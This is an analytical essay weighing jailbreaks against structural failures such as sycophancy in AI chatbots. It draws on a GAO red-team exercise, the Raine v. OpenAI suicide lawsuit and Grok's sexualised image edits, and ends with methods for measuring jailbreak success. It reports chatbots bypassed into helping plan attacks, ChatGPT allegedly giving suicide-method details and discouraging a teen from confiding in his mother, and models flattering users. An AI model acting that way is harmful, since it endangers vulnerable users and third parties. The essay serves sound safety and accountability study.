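# Prompt-Level Jailbreaks and Structural Safety Failures in Deployed AI Products: Which Deserves Priority and How to Tell

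## The two kinds of failure and the dispute over which comes first

An AI product such as ChatGPT or Claude can do harm in two broad ways. The first is a jailbreak, in which a user deliberately finds a wording that gets the product to answer a request its maker trained it to refuse. The second has no settled name, but "structural failure" is a fair label. The product does roughly what its maker built it to do, without anyone trying to defeat it, and the harm comes from its design or from the targets and deadlines that the company's staff work under. Companies, governments and charities have limited money for preventing either kind of failure, and they disagree about which to tackle first.

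The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, provided a clear example of jailbreaking in spring 2026. Its investigators covertly asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for help with a simulated attack, either a bombing or an assault on the electrical grid. All four products refused some requests at first. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), the investigators then got past the safeguards and got usable information from each product in less than 12 hours of testing. GAO judged the resulting plans largely viable, though its staff had also used outside sources and their own experience to write them.

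A structural failure can look much milder. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes an exchange in which someone asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it was all right to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and faulted the park. The most popular human reply on Reddit was that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home.

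The exchange comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which also tested how such replies affect people. In the study, 800 participants discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with either a flattering or a non-flattering chatbot. The flattered group came away about 25% more convinced they were in the right and about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated the chatbot's answers more highly and were keener to use it again. These are questionnaire answers, so nobody knows how many apologies went unmade, but the effects appeared without any participant having to trick the chatbot.

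### The terms, and the layers of a product

A jailbreak is a way of wording or arranging prompts that gets an AI product to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Safeguards are the measures a developer adds to stop harmful outputs: refusal training, classifiers, access limits and monitoring. A safety classifier is a smaller AI system that checks requests and replies and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Red-teaming is testing a system by trying to make it fail, as GAO did in its exercise.

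The definition of a jailbreak is imprecise because it depends on what counts as harmful. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that nobody has a formal definition of harmfulness. Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an attack succeeded, and many of these automatic judges count any reply other than a refusal as a success, even when the content is harmless.

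A successful jailbreak also may not help the attacker much. Uplift is what an AI product adds to a person's ability to do harm, beyond the tools already available. Anthropic, which makes Claude, asked GAO whether the tests showed any advantage over ordinary internet searches. International Business Times UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that GAO agreed a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring any gain in speed was outside its scope. The test is therefore good evidence that safeguards failed in spring 2026, but weak evidence of how much an attacker would have gained.

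Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain, such as biology, whereas an ordinary jailbreak may work on only one. Organisations set different cut-offs for "most". In 2025 Anthropic wrote of techniques that extract detailed and accurate answers to a majority of questions in a domain, while FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, requires success on more than three quarters of them. A technique that works on 60% of questions could therefore count as universal for Anthropic but not for FAR.AI.

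Prompt injection is a different attack, in which the user is the victim. Someone hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, such as a web page or an email, and the system follows them.

A structural failure is a harm that comes from a product's design or from its maker's targets, incentives and procedures, and that needs no attacker. Two terms often used in discussing these failures are sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest, and engagement-driven design, which means shaping a product to increase how long or how often people use it. The two often occur together, but a model can learn flattery from its training even if no one at the company asked for longer sessions.

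It helps to picture a deployed product as five layers, with the model at the top and the company underneath.

| Layer | What it contains | How a jailbreak gets in | How a structural failure gets in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained network that writes the replies | A prompt slips past refusal training | Training on user approval rewards flattery |
| Safeguards | Classifiers, access limits, monitoring | A prompt or reply slips past the classifier | The company builds defences against attackers and none against harm in ordinary use |
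| Interface | Chat window, memory, personas, connected tools | Each new input channel gives attackers another route | Features encourage dependence or longer sessions |
| Business targets | Goals for growth, retention and revenue | No direct entry, but the targets limit spending on defence | Staff optimise for use over benefit |
| Company procedures | Release dates, testing, incident response | Slow patching leaves a known jailbreak open | A rushed launch cuts short the tests that would have found the harm |

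Most published descriptions of safety work concern the upper layers. In October 2024 Anthropic set out a plan for four successive barriers. Access controls decide which users get which protections. Classifiers then read the prompt and score the reply while the model is still writing it. Slower and more capable classifiers review the conversation afterwards, and a response team patches any jailbreaks that turn up. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes a comparable range of measures, from sandboxes during research to blocking and monitoring after release. These measures are well suited to catching an attacker. The person asking about the rubbish would pass through every one of Anthropic's barriers, because they don't screen for that kind of question or answer.

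### Jailbreaks first

The argument for putting jailbreaks first rests on tail risk, meaning a small chance of a very large loss. In a made-up example, suppose that a poorly guarded model adds a one in 100,000 chance each year of an attack that kills a million people, and that a design flaw kills one in ten million of a product's hundred million users each year. Each causes ten expected deaths a year. But deaths from the design flaw will show up in the statistics, while the attack will most likely be invisible until the year it happens. The expected deaths from an attack also rise as the model becomes more capable, even if the number of users stays the same.

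Leading developers have built their safety frameworks, the voluntary policies that tie a model's abilities to the protections it must have, around this kind of loss. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons. At that point, Anthropic recommends, a developer should make a strong case that its protections are hard to get around reliably by jailbreaking. For weapons worse than any past pandemic, the protections should hold even against well-resourced attackers. (Anthropic has revised the policy twice since, including the wording of that second threshold.)

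OpenAI's equivalent is its Preparedness Framework. The April 2025 version defined two levels: High, for abilities that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical, for abilities that could open unprecedented ones. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model needs them during development. In August 2026, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, then an upcoming model. Less than two weeks later, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework.

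FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) argues that an attacker refused by one product will simply try the next, so everyone's security depends heavily on the weakest capable model within reach. It reports that finding a universal jailbreak costs more than a hundred times as much for the best defended of four leading models as for the worst. Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the GAO audit, also saw urgency, saying that without legislation a major AI-assisted attack was only a matter of time.

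The developers did not weigh jailbreaks against all other failures in their frameworks, although people sometimes cite these documents as if they had and found jailbreaks worse. Anthropic writes that its policy deals only with catastrophic risks and that other teams and policies handle its other concerns. OpenAI moved persuasion out of its framework in 2025 and deals with it elsewhere. Each company limited its framework to severe harm and then ranked the risks within that limit, so the rankings show which severe harms the company fears most but not how they compare with the harm of flattery on a massive scale.

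### Structure first

The best-known text on the other side is *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor. Their central example is the phishing email. A phishing email is an ordinary email that mentions a deadline and asks the reader to click a link. The malicious part is behind the link, and the model has no access to it. A developer therefore can't stop a model from writing phishing emails without stopping it from writing emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor think the same is true of most misuse, and conclude that the main defences belong outside the model, such as in email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses.

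They also explain the incentives well. A developer that finds its model giving out dangerous information can fix that and avoid bad press. But if it builds the strongest possible hacking pipeline around its own model, it may discover a problem it cannot fix and would then have to admit to releasing the model anyway, so the company is better off not finding out.

People cite this essay for more than it claims. It covers misuse, such as students cheating on homework, but not a product that flatters people. It puts people relying too much on flawed legal or medical advice outside its scope, and adds that studying the model makes sense there. It also allows exceptions for outputs that are harmful however they are used, such as sexual images of children. Part of the essay is now dated. In 2024 it said that red-teaming should give early warning of models able to run a complex cyberattack from start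 to finish. By August 2026, OpenAI was treating something close to that as a real possibility in its own product. The point about missing context still holds, and I think more firmly than the point about modest capabilities, because a more capable model still has no access to what lies behind the link.

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents in aviation, spaceflight and medicine, has taught for decades that safety is a property of a whole system, including its managers and regulators, and that a system can kill people even when every component works to specification. After the Bletchley Park summit on AI, an opinion piece from AlgoSoc (2023), a Dutch research programme, examined AI policy from a safety engineering perspective. Its author thought the summit's focus on "frontier models" had begun to look like "safety washing".

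The claim that incentives keep reproducing the same failures makes this a point about priorities rather than just engineering. Cheng and colleagues describe a loop in which users prefer flattering replies, developers train models partly on those preferences, and the next model flatters users too. In their 2025 preprint, they wrote that developers face few incentives to curb sycophancy because it drives engagement. In the published version, they wrote that developers "may" face little incentive. The softer wording is better because their experiments measured what users like, which doesn't show how companies make decisions internally.

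Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) make a similar complaint about research in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. Based on 1,178 safety and reliability papers, they find that corporate research increasingly concentrates on what happens before release. They also say that company risk disclosures focus on malicious users and ignore profit-driven uses that may do equal harm. Published papers are an imperfect guide because companies also do safety work that they never publish, though Strauss and colleagues count that secrecy as part of the problem.

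### No real contrast

A third position holds that the contrast between jailbreaks and structural failures is false, because weak safeguards themselves result from company choices. Some of the best evidence for it comes from people who put jailbreaks first. FAR.AI's researchers report that every weakness they found belongs to a known class of attack, and that other developers already run defences against these attacks in production. They write, "Security today is a choice, not a limit of technology." Anthropic offers a structural explanation for why a company might choose badly and leave its product open to jailbreaks. If one developer pauses to add protections and others don't, the least protected developers set the pace.

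The but-for test asks whether a harm would still have happened if one factor had been absent. The harm would not have happened without the attacker's prompt, and quite possibly would not have happened if the company had not decided to skip a standard classifier. Both factors pass the test, so each side can identify a cause without addressing the other side's argument.

I think "a choice" accurately describes only one part of the problem, the gap between the worst and best defended products. Rando and colleagues argue that existing defences against jailbreaks are ad hoc, and that there is little hope of building them on principled foundations. A company could spend generously on defence and still have its product jailbroken by a skilled attacker, and I don't think that should count as a failure of corporate structure.

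*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the practical argument that some measures work best in the model and others in the system or setting around it, and that blanket statements against either don't help in choosing between them.

### Four questions inside one

"Which comes first?" runs together at least four questions, and a person can answer them differently without contradiction.

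Counting cases could show which kind of failure causes more harm now, but the available counts are poor. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, sorted cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 1,200 entries, into six mechanisms. Three involve intent to harm, including misuse and attacks on AI systems. The others are AI errors, failures of human oversight, and "integration harm", where a product causes harm simply because of the setting in which it is deployed. She warns against treating the database as a complete count. It depends on journalists, who favour striking events, and it mostly misses harms that don't occur as a single event, such as the effect of AI companions on human relationships. That bias probably makes structural harm look smaller than it is.

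Past incidents provide little evidence about which kind of failure could cause the most harm. That evidence has to come from testing what models can do and reasoning about who would use those abilities. The jailbreaks-first camp is strongest on this question. Someone can accept that flattery does more damage this year and still worry more about biological weapons.

Jailbreaks may be easier to reduce than sycophancy, at least in the worst-defended products. According to FAR.AI, the methods for defending those products are public and rivals already use them. In Cheng and colleagues' study of sycophancy, neither making the chatbot's tone more neutral nor telling participants that the advice came from an AI significantly weakened the effect on their judgement, which rules out two of the easiest remedies. Safeguards can also make a model refuse too much, turning away legitimate biologists and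 marketers along with attackers.

Different parties can reduce different harms. Only the developer can change how it trains a model, but an email provider can block a phishing link whichever model wrote the message, and no single developer can fix a competitor's weak safeguards. Hoffmann similarly argues that security practices can reduce misuse and attacks but not integration harm.

### Who has to decide

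The head of safety for a product can usually tighten a classifier or order more red-teaming on their own authority, but they usually can't change the company's growth target. They may reasonably start with jailbreaks even if they believe the growth target does more damage, provided they also raise the problem with someone who can change the target.

A regulator can impose the same minimum standard on every company at once, which removes the competitive penalty that Anthropic describes. Some rules already cover company procedures. OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework in May to show how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Courts can also address design defects through product liability law. A design defect is a flaw in the product's design, rather than in how one unit was made or how somebody used it.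 Strauss and colleagues point to lawsuits against Character.AI, a maker of companion chatbots, over bots that were allegedly addictive by design. Because this allegation concerns the product itself, a classifier aimed at attackers would not address it.

Audits will tend to find jailbreaks more readily than structural failures, regardless of how common each is, because auditors can see only some of the evidence. GAO's staff needed less than 12 hours with each product to show that its safeguards could fail. To show that a product slowly makes people more dependent, an auditor would want months of conversation logs and the company's incident reports, which Strauss and colleagues complain that companies do not share.

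Finally, a funder should care more about what the next grant would add than about which problem is bigger. If developers already pay for jailbreak defences because they fear catastrophe and bad press, a charity may do more good by paying for independent studies of ordinary use. But if FAR.AI is right that some leading developers have neglected even the standard defences, public testing that embarrasses them could be a better use of the money.

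## How to decide what caused a harm

Since the but-for test can point to the attacker and the company at once, an investigator should apply it to one event at a time and say exactly which factor to remove. A workable procedure has four steps:

1. Write out the chain of events from the product to the harm.
2. Apply the but-for test separately to the user's wording, to each design feature and to each company decision.
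3. Repeat the request in plain words, to see whether the user needed a bypass at all.
4. If they did, ask whether the company could have foreseen the bypass and prevented it cheaply.

Raine v. OpenAI is a good practice case because both sides can cite it as support. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. Their *First Amended Complaint*, by the law firm Edelson PC, alleges design defects, features meant to deepen dependence, and safety testing cut from months to a week. OpenAI responded in November. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine's ChatGPT Rule Violations as Potential Cause*, which relied on reports by NBC News and Bloomberg, the company denied that ChatGPT caused the death and pointed to Raine's misuse of it, including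 getting round its safety measures. It also said that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times.

Everything below from the complaint is an allegation, and everything from OpenAI's answer is the company's account of itself. (In the US, the Suicide & Crisis Lifeline takes calls and texts on 988.)

### Writing out the chain

The chain should start well before the first harmful reply. Beside each link, the investigator notes who asserts it and whether the other side disputes it. For Raine it runs roughly as follows:

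1. In May 2024 OpenAI released GPT-4o, the model Adam later used, and changed its written rules for conversations about suicide. The lawyers quote both sets of rules, so anyone can check the wording. The effect of the change is in dispute.
2. In September 2024 Adam started using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork, and by late autumn he was confiding in it. His suicidal thoughts were older than that. The complaint quotes a message in which he dated them to about age 11, and OpenAI relies on the same fact.
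3. By January 2025, the lawyers allege, ChatGPT was giving him detailed information about suicide methods.
4. In March he told ChatGPT about attempts on his life. It allegedly suggested getting help, carried on the conversation, and advised him against opening up to his mother.
5. On 11 April, hours before he died, it allegedly answered a practical question about a method.

The chain contains two possible routes to Adam's death. ChatGPT may have given him information he could use, and it may have drawn him away from people who could have helped. OpenAI's argument about circumvention applies only to the information. Nobody suggests that he tricked ChatGPT into advising him against talking to his mother, so even if OpenAI is right about circumvention, it may still have to answer for the isolation.

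### Removing one factor at a time

In one exchange in March 2025, Adam asked ChatGPT about a method and it gave him crisis resources. He then gave an innocent reason for asking, and it answered. Without that reason ChatGPT might well have kept refusing, so his wording plausibly passes the but-for test for that one answer. His wording is much less plausible as a cause of his death, because the lawyers quote exchanges from just before and from the following weeks in which he asked openly and still got an answer.

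Design features are harder to test because they work together. GPT-4o's memory, which OpenAI turned on by default, saved personal details from one conversation to the next. The lawyers argue that it made ChatGPT feel like a confidant who knew him. They also say that it had recorded his age and that he called ChatGPT his "primary lifeline". Without memory, he might have become less attached, but a safeguard would have had less information to use. An investigator can't clearly answer whether memory caused the harm without specifying what would replace it, either no memory at all or a memory that also feeds a crisis check.

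Flattery raises a different difficulty because a chatbot delivers it in the same sentences as its content. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* (2026) describes a June 2026 ruling in which a California judge let stand a jury verdict against Meta and YouTube, finding substantial evidence that Instagram's design features had harmed a child regardless of the content on the platform. In that case, one can at least imagine the same posts in a less compulsive app. To separate a chatbot's flattery from its content, an investigator needs a second version of the model, trained to flatter less, and has to give both versions the same conversations.

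Of OpenAI's decisions, the lawyers put most weight on the rules it set for ChatGPT. In its 2022 guidelines, OpenAI told ChatGPT to refuse self-harm content. In May 2024, it told ChatGPT to give people space to feel heard, to offer crisis resources, and not to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, it moved self-harm from its list of disallowed content to a section on topics to handle with extra care.

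The complaint's own details complicate this argument. If ChatGPT was already discussing methods in January 2025, the February revision can't have started those discussions, although Adam's use rose steeply afterwards. The February rules also still prohibited ChatGPT from encouraging or enabling self-harm. If the quoted replies are genuine, the model was breaking those rules, and a stricter rule would have helped only if the model had followed it better. That is plausible, since a flat refusal is simpler to train and check than an instruction to keep talking without enabling self-harm, but nobody has shown it. The 2022 text is also narrower than the lawyers' reading of it. It covered content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm, which fits a question about methods better than a confession of despair.

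The short duration of the testing is a weak candidate for a but-for cause. The lawyers say OpenAI squeezed its evaluation into a week to launch a day before a Google event. They also cite later OpenAI figures in which GPT-4o handled requests for self-harm instructions correctly 100% of the time when testers sent a single prompt, but 73.5% of the time in multi-turn conversations. If OpenAI relied on single prompts before launch, as the lawyers infer, three more months of the same tests would have produced more perfect scores, so the type of test mattered more than the time spent on it. OpenAI also had another eleven months between the launch and Adam's death to run a better test.

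### Asking again in plain words

To find out whether a bypass was necessary, an investigator strips out the pretext, role-play or disguise and sends the bare request. Chatbots don't give the same answer every time, so each version has to go in many times. Suppose the disguised request gets a harmful answer in a share *p₁* of attempts, and the plain request in a share *p₀*. If the disguise never turns a harmful answer into a refusal, the share of successful attempts that needed the disguise is

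(*p₁* − *p₀*) / *p₁*

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how many lung cancers among smokers are due to smoking. In a hypothetical example, if the disguised request works 80% of the time and the plain one works 60% of the time, only a quarter of the disguised request's successes needed the disguise. If the plain one works 2% of the time, 97.5% of those successes needed it. An investigator who tried only the disguised version would see 80% in both cases and would probably call both jailbreaks.

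The replay has to match the original conditions, including the model version, earlier messages and saved memories. A request may get a different reply in an empty chat window than it did after months of messages. OpenAI pulled GPT-4o from its consumer app on 13 February 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. A faithful replay of Adam's conversations therefore now depends on what OpenAI has kept.

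His logs already contain a rough version of the experiment, since he sometimes gave a pretext and sometimes didn't. In the complaint's excerpts, the plain requests often worked, but that is weak evidence because the family's lawyers chose the excerpts. OpenAI replies that the complaint quotes selectively and leaves out necessary context (Thubron, *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*). The full logs are under seal. An independent reader with access could mark every request about methods as plain or disguised and calculate how often each kind worked.

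### Could the company have seen it coming?

A bypass may have been necessary for the harm, and the company may still have been wrong not to stop it. California law has a similar rule. Broadly, a manufacturer can blame the user's misuse for an injury only if the misuse was so extraordinary that the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen it.

OpenAI would have trouble meeting that standard for the March exchange. The lawyers allege that ChatGPT had just offered to help if Adam's purpose was harmless, and that he then gave it a harmless purpose. They say he learned how to get around the safeguard from ChatGPT itself. OpenAI's terms of use also forbid bypassing its safety measures, so the company presumably foresaw that users might try.

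The burden of a precaution is less certain. In a 1947 opinion, the American judge Learned Hand proposed that a precaution is worth taking when its burden is smaller than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss. For a chatbot, much of the burden falls on other users. If ChatGPT stopped accepting innocent reasons for questions about suicide, it would turn away novelists, students and worried friends. A narrower rule, which ignored the innocent reason only when the same person had recently described their own suicidal plans, would affect few novelists. OpenAI may already have been able to detect when to apply such a rule, since the lawyers allege that its systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence.

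Thubron reports that after the suit, OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with under-18s. So the company was able to impose a tighter rule, but that doesn't establish what drawbacks the rule would have had a year earlier, or how reliably ChatGPT can tell who is under 18.

These answers are enough to classify the harm. If the user needed the bypass and the company could not reasonably have stopped it, the harm counts as a jailbreak. If the plain request would have worked, the harm was not a jailbreak, and the product's design is the next thing to examine. If the user needed a bypass that the company could have stopped with little effort, the harm counts as both a jailbreak and a structural failure, as prompt injection often does.

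### When removing any one factor changes nothing

The but-for test fails in cases that philosophers call overdetermined, where each of two causes would have been enough to produce the harm. For example, two fires, each big enough to destroy a house, might merge and burn it down. Removing either fire would not have saved the house, so under the test neither one caused the loss.

AI products can easily produce harms that have two causes, each sufficient on its own. Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful answer to anyone who offers a pretext, and also to anyone who has been talking to it for long enough. A user does both. If an engineer fixes only the handling of pretexts and replays the conversation, the chatbot gives the same harmful answer. The same happens if a colleague fixes only the long-conversation problem. Each could truthfully report that their fix alone would have made no difference,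 and the company might then make neither fix.

The remedy is to remove factors in groups as well as one at a time. Five suspected factors give 31 possible groups, so an investigator will normally test only the few that make sense together. Legal theorists have a more exact version called the NESS test, which Richard Wright developed from work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Under this test, a factor is a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the harm. Each fire qualifies because it is sufficient by itself, and the pretext and the long conversation qualify too. California juries use a looser test and decide whether a factor was "substantial", meaning more than remote or trivial, even if it was not the only cause.

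OpenAI's answer can be read as a claim that Adam's death was overdetermined. Thubron reports that the company cites suicidal thoughts from age 11, cries for help that people around him allegedly ignored, and a change in medication that he said made him worse. These facts make it more likely that he would have died without ChatGPT, but they don't establish it, because most people who have suicidal thoughts do not die by suicide. Crisis safeguards are also meant for users with this kind of history. Even under the NESS test, the family would have to show that ChatGPT's replies were part of a set of conditions sufficient for his death, and replaying the chat logs cannot prove that about one person.

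### Asking why each control failed

Nancy Leveson distrusts chains of events for another reason. An investigator can always add one more link, and tends to stop at whoever is convenient to blame. Investigators using her method, CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory), treat an accident as a failure of control and do not look for a single root cause.

Investigators using CAST first define the loss and draw the control structure, a map of everyone and everything that was supposed to keep the danger in check, the actions each could take, and the feedback each received. For each control, they then ask what it was responsible for and what it did. Above all, they ask why that seemed reasonable at the time to the people in charge, given what they knew and the pressures on them. Finally, they look for problems that affect the whole structure, such as poor communication or standards that slipped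 over the years, and recommend changes.

In Raine, the monitoring system alone yields two separate findings. The lawyers allege that OpenAI's systems flagged those 377 messages but never ended a conversation. They also allege that OpenAI's moderation tool gave Adam's last photograph a self-harm score of 0%. Attributing both to a single root cause, such as "moderation failed", would hide the difference between failing to act on correct flags and failing to flag the photograph at all. A better image classifier would have fixed only the second failure.

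Fear of false alarms may explain why sensible people left the flags unconnected to any action. The plaintiffs' petition in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) cites OpenAI's claim of more than 700 million weekly users in August 2025. With 700 million users, a check that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 each week would raise 70,000 false alarms a week. That would be a good reason not to call the police each time, but a much weaker reason to let the conversation continue. The Raines' lawyers point out that ChatGPT already refuses requests for copyrighted text without human review. An investigator would want to know whether the scores existed while Adam was alive, which teams could see them, and whether anyone proposed acting on them.

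His parents were also a control, but they had no feedback. OpenAI announced parental controls only after the lawsuit, and the lawyers allege that these still didn't alert a parent when a child discussed suicide. CAST requires the investigator to ask what the parents could have known, whereas someone applying only the but-for test might write "the parents did not intervene" and stop there.

CAST produces an unranked list of repairs and no verdict, so it suits a safety team better than a court, which has to decide whether a particular defendant is liable.

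### What would decide between the accounts

OpenAI offered a third explanation. On the day the family sued, it published a post called "Helping people when they need it most". Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) describes the post as an outline of safeguards the company hoped to improve. As quoted in the complaint, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training "may degrade" as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might point to a hotline at first but, many messages later, give an answer its safeguards should have prevented.

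If that happened to Adam, the failure was structural, because long conversations are ordinary use, and the lawyers allege that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to encourage them. The lawyers still call this explanation a distraction and blame the decision to drop the refusal rule instead. They say that ChatGPT often gave no warning even in a first exchange. The logs would show a different pattern under each of the three accounts.

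| Evidence in the full logs | Adam got round working safeguards | OpenAI's rules and training let the replies through | Safeguards weakened as conversations grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests about methods | ChatGPT mostly refused | ChatGPT often answered | It refused early in a conversation and answered late |
| First exchange of a new conversation | Refusal or referral to help | Often no warning | Refusal or referral to help |
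| What followed the 100 or more referrals | He gave a pretext, then got an answer | The conversation went on without any pretext | Referrals became rarer with length |

We can't decide much from the number of referrals alone. The lawyers concede that ChatGPT sometimes offered crisis resources, and both sides could be right, since it could have done so over 100 times and also given him dangerous information. The next few messages after each referral matter more, and they may well follow one pattern in December and another in April.

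The court is far from deciding any of this. On 3 February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy of the Superior Court of California coordinated Raine with eleven other cases against OpenAI, with OpenAI's support and over the Raines' opposition. He also paused all twelve until a trial judge took over, which barred new motions over evidence and further challenges to the pleadings. Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reports that by late July a judge was planning litigation that could last for years, and that plaintiffs' lawyers expected about two dozen suits to become 50 or more. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) put the number of coordinated suits at 33 on 1 December. On the same day, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco*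 (2026) described the families as still learning whether the law could hold the company responsible.

The eventual result may not answer the causal question either. Product liability law traditionally covers only products, and OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service" in its filings, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). If the judge agrees with OpenAI, the product liability claims could fail before anyone rules on what caused the death. A settlement would also leave the cause undecided. An earlier case against Character.AI settled before the court reached the merits, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*.

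### Grok's images of real people

The Grok episode is much easier to classify. In late December 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made it simple to edit any photograph on his social network X with its chatbot Grok. Users began replying to photographs of women, and sometimes children, asking Grok to put them in revealing clothes. Grok often complied and posted the result publicly under the original picture.

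Someone posted a photograph, a stranger made a request, and Grok published a sexualised image of a person who never agreed to it. The request and the editing feature, which worked on other people's photographs without their consent, both pass the but-for test, because without either one there would have been no image. The plain-words step requires no work, because the typical request was already in plain words. Many of these users meant to humiliate someone, but they didn't have to defeat a safeguard to do it.

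Musk instead said that Grok makes images only when users ask for them and that it refuses anything illegal. He acknowledged that "adversarial hacking" of its prompts might occasionally produce something unexpected, which xAI would then fix. Such hacking may explain some of the most explicit pictures, which an investigator should classify separately, but it can't account for the number of sexualised images Grok produced. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, some 23,000 of which appeared to show children. The New York Times estimated about 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. The two estimates cover different periods and use different definitions, but even the lower one is far too large to be the work of people with special skill at defeating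 safeguards.

The restrictions that followed were a crude but-for test of the feature. On 9 January 2026 X limited Grok's image tools on its social network to paying subscribers, and the number of images fell sharply. The fall suggests that easy access caused much of the harm, although public anger and the threat of investigations may also have deterred some users. About a week later X said it had blocked Grok's account on the network from editing images of real people to put them in revealing clothes. The repair was incomplete, because reporters could still get such images from Grok's separate app in the following weeks. This fits CAST's warning against fixing one control and neglecting the one next to it.

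### Two common mistakes

Breaking a product's rules can be a jailbreak only if it involves bypassing the product's safeguards. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI says that Adam broke three rules: he used ChatGPT without a parent's permission, used it for self-harm, and bypassed its safety measures. Only the third could be a jailbreak. Whether a user has a parent's permission has nothing to do with how a prompt is worded, and a person who openly asks a forbidden question breaks the terms of use without bypassing the safeguards that determine what the product will refuse. A company that counts every breach of its terms as a jailbreak will report too many attacks, and will probably spend money on detecting clever prompts when plain ones already work.

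The opposite mistake is to call any bad outcome a design failure. The complaint quotes Altman's estimate that about 1,500 people a week had probably talked to ChatGPT about suicide and still died, and the lawyers present this as the company agreeing that it faces an epidemic. But with hundreds of millions of users, there would be many such deaths even if ChatGPT had never made anyone worse. We can't tell from the estimate how many of these people ChatGPT harmed, how many it failed to help, and how many it could not have helped.

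Anyone who alleges a design failure should therefore be able to name the design that would have prevented the harm and say who would be worse off under it. The Raines' lawyers want a return to flat refusal, which might leave some people in distress with nobody to talk to. They also cite a gentler design that a group of clinicians proposed in September 2025. As soon as a user expressed suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT would say that it is not human and can't give the support they need, and would direct them to someone they trust or to a crisis line. Running both designs on Adam's logged conversations would at least show how often each would have changed what he read.

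## How to measure the danger of a jailbreak

Researchers usually describe a jailbreak by its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a product answers when someone uses the technique. The rate depends heavily on what the testers count as an answer and how many attempts they allow, so two teams can try the same technique on the same model and publish very different numbers.

### What counts as a success

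Someone has to judge which replies are harmful. Judges that count anything short of a refusal as harmful will inflate the rate, as Rando and colleagues complain, but a stricter judge has to know whether the content would work. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) points out that telling a good bomb design from a bad one takes a lot of expertise, which a language model acting as the judge may also lack. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes scoring rules under which a bounty programme for jailbreaks gives points when a reply contains the components a real answer would need. Checking for components is quicker than hiring an expert, but it won't catch every mistake that would make the instructions useless.

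The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the safeguards of most leading developers. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* similarly warns that a high compliance rate in its own tests may not indicate risk, because the rate doesn't measure whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it.

A jailbreak's success rate should also be compared with a baseline from plain requests, as in the replay test for causes. AISI's testers found that some products answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak. MLCommons, an industry group that runs AI benchmarks, reports a "resilience gap", the fall in a system's safety score when testers attack it. All 39 models it tested scored lower under attack than in ordinary use. A small gap can also mean that a model already answers harmful requests without being attacked.

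The number of attempts can matter more than the judge or the baseline. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If *p* is 1%, a single attempt works 1% of the time, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and 300 give 95%. A developer could accurately report 1% and a critic 95% for the same jailbreak. These figures assume that attempts are independent, which isn't fully true, since a model may refuse one request every time and answer another every time. A company that watches for repeated refusals can also ban the account long before the 300th attempt, and the attacker still has to recognise which reply is good.

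### The jailbreak tax

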